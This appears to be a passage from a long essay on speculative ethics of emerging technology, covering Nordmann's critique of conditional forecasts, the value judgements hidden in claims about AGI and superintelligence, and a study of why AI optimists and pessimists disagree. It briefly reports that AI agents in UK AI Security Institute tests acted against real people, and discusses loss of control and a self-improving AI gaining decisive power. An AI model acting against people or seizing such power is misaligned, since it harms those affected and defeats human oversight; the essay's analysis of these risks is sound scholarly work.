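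Supporters of research on ageing can also argue for it without making the mistake of leaving out the uncertainty. They could estimate the chance that a project will succeed, the number of lives it would then save, and what else the money could do. Opponents could dispute each figure.

Nordmann contrasts the ageing example with a warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if global warming continues on its current trend. This is also a conditional about an alarming future, but he says it led people to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it. Both questions concern the past and present, where there is evidence. The warning didn't require people to assume a new scientific breakthrough or lead them to call for an ethics of life under water.

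He overstates the contrast when he says the warning did not motivate public preparation. In 2008 a Dutch state committee recommended planning for a sea-level rise of up to 1.3 metres by 2100. But the committee was extending a measured trend using known physics, so its advice fits the rest of his argument. Preparing for a future is reasonable when there is evidence that its conditions are being met.

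### Credulity presented as foresight

Nordmann argues that a forecast should guide action only if it comes with reasons to expect the future it describes, and that much writing on enhancement gave no such reasons.

Sometimes writers pointed to bolder predictions instead of giving evidence that their own were feasible. A 2006 article in the *Guardian* imagined people 30 years later with memory enhancements, brain implants and a life expectancy of 110. It said this was not far-fetched because it was the most conservative of several scenarios. The journalist had not asked cognitive scientists or medical researchers whether it was feasible.

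Other writers extrapolated from past progress. Draft minutes from a 2006 workshop reported that paralysed patients could send a computer 40 bits a minute, about five letters, compared with 2 bits in 2002. According to the minutes, similar progress might let them communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Two data points can't establish that date, because it depends on the type of growth assumed. If the rate rose by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would reach about 173 bits a minute, or some 22 letters, by 2020. If it multiplied by 20 every four years, it would pass the speed of speech, roughly 6,000 bits a minute on the same scale, by about 2013. Nordmann objected more fundamentally that controlling a device through concentration was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend.

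The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were already attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann replied that they do the opposite, since plumbing, for example, makes the world easier to live in but leaves people's bodies as limited as before.

Nordmann also accused Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption, and that it was therefore important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann read this as a step from "we can't be sure it won't happen" to "it's as likely as not". That reading is uncharitable, because a person can consider a possibility without thinking it as likely as its opposite. But Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out is not evidence for it.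 As he pointed out, engineers cannot necessarily build everything the laws of nature allow.

### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

The argument that critics of AI forecasts use most often has three premises:

1. People have limited time and attention for ethical questions.
2. Debates about improbable technologies use some of it up.
3. The existing developments that go without it matter more.

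If all three are true, speculative ethics wastes valuable attention. Nordmann's main example of a neglected development was deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that can relieve tremors or severe depression. It can also change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He thought that deep-brain stimulation and "smart" environments, which use radio tags to track objects and steer behaviour, both needed more ethical attention than imaginary mind-reading machines.

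The editors of a 2007 book on nanoethics argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores opportunity costs, meaning whatever else the same people could have done. While ethicists discussed the privacy of thoughts, few examined how remote monitoring would change the relationship between patients, doctors and hospitals.

The first premise is hard to deny for a single researcher, who can't write two papers at once. It is less obvious for a whole society, because an alarming topic can attract people and money that would not otherwise have gone to ethics. Neither article measures whether this happens, so the second premise remains an assumption about attention, though studies of public concern can test it. The third premise combines a factual judgement about likelihood with a moral judgement about importance, so even proof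 that attention had shifted would not show that the shift was a mistake.

### Questions that nobody could answer

Nordmann's third and most philosophical argument is that people have no basis for judging whether a radically altered human being would be an improvement. Their standards come from their present lives as limited, vulnerable beings, but they would have to judge a world in which that way of life has gone.

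He considers several solutions. Appealing to a fixed human nature is implausible, since people have changed along with their tools. Using present conditions as the standard seems arbitrary if the scenario makes them irrelevant. Deciding on behalf of future people would be paternalistic, and accepting whatever they choose would mean giving up ethical judgement altogether.

Nordmann says people avoid the difficulty by treating a human being as a machine with separate settings, which lets them ask for a stronger, faster or longer-lived version without asking what the whole person would be like. Someone can easily wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, and education offers a familiar way to try, but it is much harder to say whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. Nordmann wonders whether a crowd of them would start fighting.

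Roache set this argument aside and doubted that the problem exists. Nordmann seems to ask for too much, because people can compare some very different lives without a complete theory of human flourishing. Most would prefer a long healthy life to a short painful one, whatever technology provides it. His argument also has less force against warnings of extinction than against promises that superintelligence will turn people into something better. Someone who thinks it would be terrible if everybody died is applying a present standard to people much like those alive now.

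Nordmann directs all three arguments at opponents of enhancement as well as supporters. An opponent who writes a long book against immortality accepts that it is a real possibility and makes it look more credible. His example is an anthology in which enthusiasts argue for enhancement and critics then respond. The debate itself suggests that the technology is coming, although neither group has shown that it is.

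### Roache's reply

Roache called speculation a red herring. She agreed that people should use ethical effort well, but argued that this means concentrating on what is most valuable, which may be neither current nor likely. An improbable outcome can deserve preparation if it would be severe enough. In expected-value terms, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as bad as 1,000 certain deaths. Roache made a similar objection to the philosophers John Weckert and James Moor, who wanted precautions only against "credible" threats. Their rule would exclude some risks that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include.

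She also warned that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. By the time a technology is certain to arrive, it may be too late to influence it.

Her reply is effective against anyone who ranks problems only by date or likelihood, but less effective against Nordmann's complaint about evidence, because her method needs at least a rough probability. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) points out that for some emerging technologies the probability is unknown. If one person guesses one in a thousand and another guesses one in a billion, the expected toll in the example above is 1,000 deaths by the first guess and a thousandth of a death by the second. How weak the evidence can be before preparation stops being worthwhile is a separate question.

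Asking what the speculation is for also narrows the dispute. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* distinguishes moral theory, where philosophers can use extreme cases to test a principle that is supposed to hold everywhere, from applied ethics, such as advising doctors. Unrealistic cases are harder to justify in applied ethics, and can do harm by diverting attention from urgent issues. Nordmann largely agrees. He does not object to asking people whether they would choose a different body, as long as nobody mistakes the question for a forecast.

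### Checking promises before debating them

Nordmann and Rip accepted some speculation but wanted less of it. They wanted ethicists to begin with "reality checks" on the promises that scientists, journalists and university press offices make, and to study particular technologies, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different problems. According to *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, Nordmann had earlier suggested that historians and statisticians check the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth, and that a scientific academy report on whether factories could build goods molecule by molecule.

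Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, turned this into a more detailed method. They agreed that ethicists should assess a promise before debating its consequences, but pointed out that nobody can check a statement about the future in advance. Ethicists can instead examine why different audiences find the promise plausible. They also divided a typical promise into claims that the technology will work, that people will use it as planned, and that it will be good.

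Their example was a chip for testing male fertility at home. They suggested assessing its feasibility in the laboratory, where researchers admit doubts that press releases leave out. The chip counted sperm by the change in electrical resistance as each cell passed between electrodes, but its developers had not yet shown that it could measure how well the cells moved. An ethicist could assess usability by asking doctors and patients how many times a man would have to repeat the test and who would tell him the result. The last claim was that the chip was desirable, which relied on values such as privacy. But a patient might want to avoid the clinic altogether, while his doctor might feel responsible for checking the test.

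Lucivero and colleagues concluded that promises about new technologies often overestimate what will work and underestimate how much morality can change. The contraceptive pill, for example, separated sex from procreation, which weakened one of the main reasons people had for condemning homosexuality. An ethicist who assessed the pill only by the values of the day would have missed this. Good assessment may therefore require scepticism about whether a technology will work, along with more imagination about how people's values could change.

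Nordmann later went further, arguing that responsible innovation does not need anticipation. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, replied that Nordmann considered only attempts to know what will happen. Other forms of anticipation explore several possible futures, or examine the assumptions behind a vision that already influences research. Nordmann recommends something like the latter, so they disagree partly about what "anticipation" means.

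### From nanotechnology to AI

Several critics of AI forecasts make Nordmann's objection, though only some of them name him. Bareis and colleagues apply his phrase to scenarios of AI catastrophe, which they say can influence politics without anyone having checked them. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a similar shift in policy, in which the speculative assumption that AGI will exist becomes a given. Governments then treat it as a limit on their other choices, even though those choices partly determine whether AGI gets built.

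The charge does not fit every warning. The 2023 pause letter asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation, and the word "risk" kept the uncertainty in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligence will kill everyone, but they argue for that forecast instead of treating a possibility as settled, so if they are wrong, the fault is in their premises. The charge would fit a minister who says that AGI might arrive by 2030 and then closes a teacher-training college because there will be no jobs for teachers. One way to detect the mistake is to ask whether a policy would still make sense if the technology arrived late or never. Testing today's models for dangerous behaviour clearly would, while closing the college would not.

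The philosopher Seth Lazar defends early ethical work on AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025). He thinks such work is especially useful when a technology is advancing quickly, could spread soon after its discovery, might turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. He thinks AI meets these conditions better than nanotechnology did because ethicists can help shape the design of AI systems. He recommends that ethicists stay within a "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from present systems and institutions, and identify particular hazards there rather than predict how everything will turn out.

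As evidence, Lazar says that researchers who warned early about discriminatory algorithms helped keep the harm smaller than many had feared. That is plausible, but he does not show how much harm there would have been without them. He also calls the claim that future risks distract from current harms "wrong on every level", but then says that whether one cause draws attention from another is an empirical matter. Only the second statement follows from his argument. It is also unclear whether his horizon includes the hardest case, AI able to transform every part of society. He believes it does, because such systems will probably resemble today's, but he accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

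### What became of the 2007 list

Nordmann listed five examples of "if and then" reasoning. One was the dilemma posed by medical tests that reveal incurable diseases, which he noted can arise with any diagnosis of an incurable illness. The other four depended on much larger changes, and by December 2026 they had turned out very differently.

One fear was that machines that read minds would take away mental privacy. Nobody can scan a passer-by's thoughts, but brain implants have advanced much further than Nordmann expected. In 2023 researchers in California used them to turn paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. In 2025 a team at Stanford University decoded sentences that volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. The team also tested a mental password to stop the implant from picking up private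 inner speech. Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024.

Supporters of molecular manufacturing expected it within 20 to 50 years and wanted to prepare the economy for global abundance. Counting from 2007, that means between 2027 and 2057, so the forecast has not yet failed. Chemists have built molecular machines, but nobody has a factory that can assemble everyday goods from molecules, and the abundance hasn't arrived.

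**Criminal law for machines.** The argument was that criminal codes should hold machines responsible if they gained more agency. That condition has largely been met. AI agents now carry out long tasks unaided, and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests some acted against real people. But criminal codes still punish only people and, in many countries, companies. In civil cases, a California law in force since January 2026 bars developers and users from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

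**Unlimited lifespan.** No treatment has ended ageing. The longest confirmed human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122.

These results cannot settle whether Nordmann was right, because he chose the examples himself and made no forecast about most of them. He complained that people had not given good reasons to expect these technologies, and a lucky guess would not answer that complaint. But he did judge whether mind-reading was feasible, and that judgement now looks wrong. He doubted that a thought is located in one person's brain, and so denied that research was even on a path towards speech-like communication. Engineers have since recorded the brain signals that accompany attempted speech and trained software to match them to words, without needing a theory of what a thought is. A reality check can therefore fail when the checker considers only one route to a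 technology.

The case of machine agency supports him in a different way. Capable agents did arrive, but anyone drafting punishments for robots in 2007 would have been preparing the wrong response. Work on who should answer for harm caused by autonomous software would have been more useful, and it did not require guessing what the machines would be like. This favours starting early on broad questions and leaving the details until there are real systems to examine.

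How long people can safely put off questions about an imagined future depends on how fast the technology spreads. A brain implant requires surgery and years of trials, which gives lawmakers time to react to the first results. A new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people through a software update, so lawmakers who wait for the first results could have no time to react.

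## How value judgements enter claims about superintelligence

A government can't decide what to do from a forecast about AI alone. It also needs a value judgement, a judgement about what matters and how much, which measurement alone can't settle. Suppose a minister learns that a new system will probably replace half a million clerks and make public services cheaper. She could ban it, tax it or subsidise it, depending on how she weighs the clerks' livelihoods against the savings. Everyone who gives policy advice makes judgements like this, but critics complain that people who talk about superintelligence build them into what sounds like a statement of fact, so that listeners accept both together.

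Speakers can bring value judgements into claims about superintelligence by setting a vague goal, choosing a loaded word, defining what counts as a disaster, claiming to speak for "humanity", or deciding how much evidence to demand.

### Vague goals

If nobody has defined a goal, each listener can imagine the result they would like. Grba quotes a speaker who said that an AI able to help people understand mathematics could "solve the economy of the world". An economy has no single right answer, because faster growth, less inequality and lower emissions can conflict. Anyone who promises to "solve" it does so without saying which of these goals should come first.

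Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term AGI makes people seem to agree on a goal when they don't. OpenAI's public definition requires systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work". According to press reports from December 2024, the company had also agreed with Microsoft that AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. By that test, a very good advertising system would count as AGI, but a free medical adviser that saved millions of poor patients might not. The public definition is broader, but it seems to leave out unpaid work such as looking after a parent with dementia.

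Mathematical definitions of intelligence can carry value judgements too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite "universal intelligence", a measure that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate, weighting each by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore counts about a thousandth as much. Favouring simplicity may be sensible in a theory of learning, but anyone who used the score as a goal for society would be deciding that simple tasks matter more than complicated ones, such as bringing up a child.

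Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a 2023 proposal to define AGI by levels instead of a single threshold, as engineers do for self-driving cars, and to state the risks that matter at each level. They admit that they can't rule out such improvements to the definition, but they still want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. This is partly because "intelligence" and "generality" sound beneficial however carefully anyone defines them, and partly because they think the field should pursue many specific goals instead of one. If it must have an overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, since people disagree about what benefits them, but it has the advantage that nobody could mistake it for a technical specification.

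The same vagueness affects promises about superintelligence. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted in *The Future is for Everyone* that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". The technology consultant Jeremy Daly objected in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that the essay uses the word more than fifty times without defining it or describing any evidence that would show Meta had built it. Meta could therefore present any new feature as progress towards superintelligence, and say that whatever its models can't do will come in a later version.

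### Loaded vocabulary

A word can recommend a policy even when its definition is clear. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI". Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) gives a historical reason to worry about the metaphor: Americans used the idea of land up for grabs to excuse imperialism and exploitation. People already lived on that land, just as the writing and pictures that AI companies gather to train their models already have authors.

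The term did not always have this association. Nerlich (2023) traced early uses to 2019, when Chinese researchers wrote about "frontier AI" in health care and called for ethical rules to govern it. An experiment could test whether the word now makes people more favourable to AI companies. Researchers could describe the same law to one group as covering "frontier" models and to another as covering "the largest" models, then compare how much freedom each group would give developers.

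Definitions of frontier AI also rest on different assumptions. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* uses the term for general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, says that policymakers use it to pick out models that could cause unusually serious harm, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Anyone who calls a model "frontier" in that sense has already said that it may be dangerous. California's SB 53 instead uses the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This amount can be measured, but lawmakers still had to decide which harms justified a special law, and the threshold excludes a small model even if it unfairly rejects a million job applicants.

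Loaded words can also make a problem sound smaller. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) discusses the criticism that "bias" makes discrimination sound like a technical glitch and draws attention away from discrimination's history. It also notes that researchers in image processing once used "hallucination" for output that was literally false but sometimes useful. The paper argues that misleading terms tend to help powerful actors and leave vulnerable people with the risks.

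Critics of AI companies use loaded words too. An article in Scientific American accuses the companies' laboratories of directing regulators towards "imaginary scenarios" with "fearmongering terminology". Calling a scenario that hasn't happened "imaginary" suggests that it is unlikely but gives no evidence for that.

### What counts as a disaster

Bostrom's 2013 paper lists three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction. One is "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. He defines technological maturity as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. So permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone alive is healthy and content.

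Grba objects that this puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a sustainable and fair society that makes no major technological progress. He is right about that, but wrong that Bostrom's 2002 essay defines existential risk partly as a failure to spread beyond Earth. The essay defines it as a threat to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition doesn't require settling other planets, though somebody could consider that part of the potential.

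The wider definition makes sense for someone who believes that an advanced civilisation could support far more lives, or much better ones, and that losing that chance for ever would be terrible. It can mislead people who don't share that view. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3 per cent chance of extinction and a 12 per cent chance of permanent stagnation, and reports a 15 per cent existential risk. A reader who would be happy with a modest, stable society should worry about the 3 per cent, but can't work out that figure from the total.

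The definition also affects which policies look safe. If technological maturity requires superintelligence, a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. A supporter of the ban who cares only about extinction would count the same outcome as a success.

### Whose interests "humanity" stands for

Claims about what superintelligence will do for humanity often treat people as if they all want the same thing. Grba says the technology industry tends to assume that people's differing interests can be neatly reconciled. He makes the same criticism of Stuart Russell's warning that machines may stop serving human interests. The criticism is less fair to Russell, because his 2019 book *Human Compatible* discusses how a machine should weigh many people's conflicting preferences.

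The assumption that people share a single interest does little harm in an argument about extinction, since everyone would die, but it does much more in an argument about wealth. In a country of ten people who each earn 100, automation might raise one person's income to 400 and lower everyone else's to 80. Total income would rise from 1,000 to 1,120, but nine of the ten people would be poorer. Someone who calls this a gain for the country has made a value judgement about how to weigh one person's gain against the losses of the other nine.

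*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares interviews from a popular technology podcast. In them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, and both thought the change could be good on average. Altman expected a better and richer society and saw no cause for alarm, while Dalio wanted governments to treat the losses as an emergency. They disagreed partly about whether the gains would spread without new policies, which is a factual question. They also disagreed about whether a change that is good on average requires urgent action for the people it hurts, and better economic data wouldn't settle that.

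Zuckerberg rejects the idea that humanity has a single set of values. He writes that humanity "is not a monoculture", and that any single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others'. He would therefore give everybody their own agent. But he also proposes auctioning extra computing power to those who want more than the free service, which he says will direct it to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". Daly answers that an auction gives computing power to whoever can pay for it. If a trading firm bids $1,000 for an hour and a patient with a rare disease can afford only $50, the firm wins, even if nearly everyone would rather help the patient.

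The backgrounds of forecasters may also matter. Grba reports that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries, and says the field pays little attention to people who already live in dangerous conditions. People with similar backgrounds may well overlook some harms. But that doesn't make their forecasts false, and Saeri and colleagues found serious concern about catastrophe among experts from 37 countries.

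### How much evidence to demand

Even someone who only wants to report the facts has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision depends on values. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one risks being wrong, and how much risk is tolerable depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a scientist needs much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

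Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and leaving others to decide what to do. Rudner had already considered this answer. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent is still accepting the hypothesis that 90 per cent is the right figure.

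Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples was research on whether chemicals called dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times reported different numbers of tumours. If pathologists count borderline cases as tumours, regulators may restrict a harmless chemical, and if they don't, regulators may allow a dangerous one. AI testers face a similar choice when they decide whether an ambiguous log shows an attempted attack.

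A simple formula shows how two people can agree on the evidence and still reach opposite decisions. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *M* the cost of releasing it if it is, and *F* the cost of withholding it if it is safe. Withholding the model has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

A company that considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a needless delay should withhold the model if *p*, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. A regulator who considers it nineteen times as bad should do so above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. If both put the probability at 10 per cent, the company will want to release the model and the regulator will want to stop it. More tests could lead them to agree only by moving the probability below 5 or above 20 per cent.

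In her later work, Douglas argued that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but can't take the place of evidence. For example, a company may stand to lose money if its model is dangerous, but that is not a reason to think the model is safe.

Zuckerberg demands different amounts of evidence for different dangers. He notes that criminals have rarely used harmful compounds, though they have been able to make them for decades, and says that society should adjust its strategy if it begins to see harmful examples of AI helping them. But he warns that delaying American models "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's lead. Daly objects that the essay offers no evidence for the one-month figure, and that waiting for examples is a terrible standard for rare catastrophes. Zuckerberg does want laboratories to keep reducing biological risks in the meantime, and he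 explains his priorities by saying that falling behind in AI would almost certainly do more lasting harm to national security than any specific problem along the way. Someone who thinks that an engineered pandemic would be worse than losing the lead should require less evidence for the biological danger and more for the danger of delay.

### When the value of future lives changes the answer

Critics often object to the weight that longtermists give to people who may never be born. How much that weight affects a decision depends on the size of the risk reduction. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, one that is certain to save 1,000 lives and another that slightly lowers the probability of human extinction. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, and Bostrom estimates that there could be 10¹⁶ future lives.

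| Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8.2 | 10 million |
| One in a thousand | 8.2 million | 10 trillion |

If one programme reduces extinction risk by one in a billion, the choice between the two depends on how much future lives count. Somebody who counts only the living should choose the programme that saves 1,000 people, because it saves over 100 times as many expected lives. If future people count equally, the extinction programme is the better choice, because it saves 10,000 times as many. The two programmes come out almost equal if each future life counts one ten-thousandth as much as a present one.

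If the extinction programme lowers the risk by one in a thousand, it is better on either view. For someone who counts only the living, it is better if it lowers the risk by more than 1,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about one in 8 million. For someone who also counts 10¹⁶ future lives, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 10¹⁶, or one in 10 trillion. Counting future lives changes the ranking only if the reduction is between those two thresholds.

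Advocates of work on AI risk often have much larger reductions in mind. In the forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, the typical AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent, and the typical forecaster with a record of accuracy put it at about 0.4 per cent. A programme that removed a thirtieth of the risk would lower the chance of extinction by one in 1,000 on the specialists' figure and by about one in 7,500 on the forecasters', both far more than one in 8 million. A critic rejecting the programme would then have to argue that even the lower estimate is much too high or that the programme wouldn't work. Both objections are about facts, but the size of the reduction would still be a guess, because nobody can measure a programme's effect on the probability of extinction.

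The calculation also assumes that people should maximise expected value. Even the better extinction programme has a 999 in 1,000 chance of making no difference, while the alternative is certain to save 1,000 people. Somebody might still choose the certain rescue over a gamble with a higher expected value. That choice involves another value judgement, about risk rather than about people who aren't born yet.

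### Three programmes from one forecast

The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that advocates can use superintelligence to support almost any policy, as we would expect if the concept were as vague as critics say. He compares stories about AGI to the principle of explosion, a rule in logic by which any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Suppose that someone accepts both "AI will bring order" and "AI will not bring order". From the first statement, it follows that either AI will bring order or the moon is made of cheese. The second rules out order, so the moon must be made of cheese. Lindsay finds contradictions of this kind in a book co-written by Henry Kissinger, which predicts that AI will create both order and instability.

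But his comparison works only against someone who holds contradictory beliefs. Advocates of opposing policies can each argue consistently from the same forecast by adding different premises. Three well-known programmes begin with the idea that superintelligence could give overwhelming power to whoever, or whatever, controls it.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Lindsay quotes Yudkowsky's earlier demand for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AGI would bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", and concluded that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. Zuckerberg wants billions of people to have their own superintelligent agents, which would compete and keep one another in check.

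| Programme | Factual premise | Value judgement | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Nobody can make superintelligence safe with methods like today's. | Avoiding extinction is worth giving up the benefits of superintelligence for a long time. | Methods that reliably give increasingly capable systems the intended goals |
| National-security race | The country that gets there first will gain a decisive advantage. | One's own government can be trusted with that advantage more than its rival can. | Rivals that copy each advance before the leader can use it |
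| Personal AI for everyone | Many competing systems will help defenders more than attackers. | People should direct AI towards their own goals, with few restrictions. | Attackers that gain more than defenders when everyone has the same model |

Researchers can already study parts of the factual premises. They can measure how long rivals take to match a new model, or give the same model to teams of attackers and defenders and see which side improves more. Courts could provide evidence too. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer, justice would be fairer, because the rich could no longer buy better representation. Daly instead expects AI lawyers, which don't tire, to overwhelm each other with motions. Comparing the length, cost and outcome of cases before and after both sides start using AI would help show who is right.

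Zuckerberg's own argument contains a problem for his programme. He accepts that a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If one laboratory used 2 per cent of the world's computing power for such a system, its effective computing power would be 2 × 100 = 200 units, against 98 for everybody else combined, and there would no longer be a balance of power. He answers that several laboratories might reach this stage at around the same time, and that they should put enough computing power into self-improvement to stay competitive while using most of it for people's own goals. But if one laboratory got there well before the others, their larger number of computers would not preserve the balance.

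He also argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of making AI serve individuals. But Daly points out that billions of people also used Facebook. Wide adoption shows that people find a product useful, but not that it would stay under control if it became much more capable.

Better evidence could therefore rule out some of these programmes, but we could not always use it to choose between the rest. Suppose everyone agreed that building superintelligence soon carried a 5 per cent risk of extinction, and that waiting 30 years would lower the risk to 1 per cent. A patient with an incurable disease might still want to go ahead, while the parents of a healthy baby might want to wait, because they have different things to lose.

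The complaint is justified when somebody says that superintelligence is coming and that one of these programmes follows, because the argument is missing at least one premise. Many of the missing premises are factual, so the debate isn't only about values. *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025) suggests that some opposing groups in AI politics have more in common than the usual labels imply. The people behind these three programmes all assume that superintelligence would be powerful enough to determine who holds power, an assumption that critics such as Lindsay reject.

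### Values in research on present harms

Defenders of work on superintelligence reply, correctly, that research on present harms depends on values too. *Decolonial AI* (2020) studies how algorithms can continue the inequalities of colonial rule, for instance in how they allocate resources. It argues that any discussion of power and inequality in AI is incomplete without that history. Someone who cares mainly about economic growth might accept every fact in the paper and still choose different priorities.

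Even measuring unfairness requires a choice. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants from one town are qualified for a job, but only 20 of 100 from another. A program that accepts exactly the qualified people treats equally qualified applicants alike, but accepts 50 per cent from one town and 20 per cent from the other. To equalise the rates, it would have to reject qualified people or accept unqualified ones. Statistics can't show which kind of equality matters more. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note, researchers now widely accept that fairness is contested in this way.

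The reply shows that both fields rely on values, but both should still state them. *Decolonial AI* states its moral framework, so readers can decide whether to accept it. Bostrom also states his assumptions about future lives. A company that promises AGI for the benefit of humanity without saying which benefits or for whom gives readers much less to examine.

The two kinds of research also differ in how much evidence they have. Investigators can interview a rejected applicant and inspect the program that rejected her, but they can't examine a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The fact that both fields use value judgements therefore doesn't answer the objection that claims about superintelligence rely on them more because there is less evidence.

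Defining "AI safety" involves a similar choice. *What Is AI Safety?* argues that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. By that definition, someone who makes hiring software fairer works in the same field as someone who studies how to control a superintelligence. Many safety researchers instead describe their field in terms of future catastrophes. Neither usage is factually wrong, but the choice between them may influence who receives a grant labelled "AI safety".

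Another reply is that a parent, a priest and a utilitarian can all want to prevent extinction for their own reasons. This is a good answer to critics who dismiss the concern as mere longtermism, but the agreement doesn't extend to Bostrom's whole definition, because most people don't think a happy society without advanced technology would be a catastrophe. It also doesn't settle how much people should give up to reduce a small risk of extinction, or who should make those sacrifices.

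### Where optimists and pessimists disagree

Koçak and colleagues tried to measure how much of the dispute about AI comes from values. Their study, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, used interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including premises the speaker implied but did not state. The models classified each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement.

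The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about the same risk and looked for the premises on which they differed. They separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement.

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
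| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk were about cause and effect or forecasts. Only a ninth were about values, less than their 16.6 per cent share of the premises. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

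In these interviews, values played a larger part in the debate about AI companions, which people already use. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her figures, but doubted that a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person. Values accounted for about a third of the disagreements about companions, although the sample was too small to show that they mattered more than their share of the premises would predict. Disputes about values are therefore not limited to distant or speculative technologies.

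One objection is that people rarely state their values in an interview. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that speakers left 42.5 per cent of value judgements unstated, compared with less than 10 per cent of factual claims. They reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that an earlier project, in which opposing experts spent months discussing AI risk, also found little moral conflict. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the models inferred the unstated values from what each speaker said, and a speaker's real reasons may differ.

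The results suggest that optimists and pessimists about extinction don't disagree mainly because they want different futures. Values could still have a large influence on the debate, because a value that both sides share won't appear as a disagreement, even if many people outside the debate reject it. The podcast's guests also talk mainly about science and technology, so they may share more assumptions than the public does.

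The study also can't test how people rank one risk against another, because it compares only arguments about the same risk. Two guests might both put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 per cent, but one might want governments to spend their next billion dollars on reducing that risk, and the other on stopping discrimination in hiring. Comparing their arguments about existential risk would show no disagreement between them.

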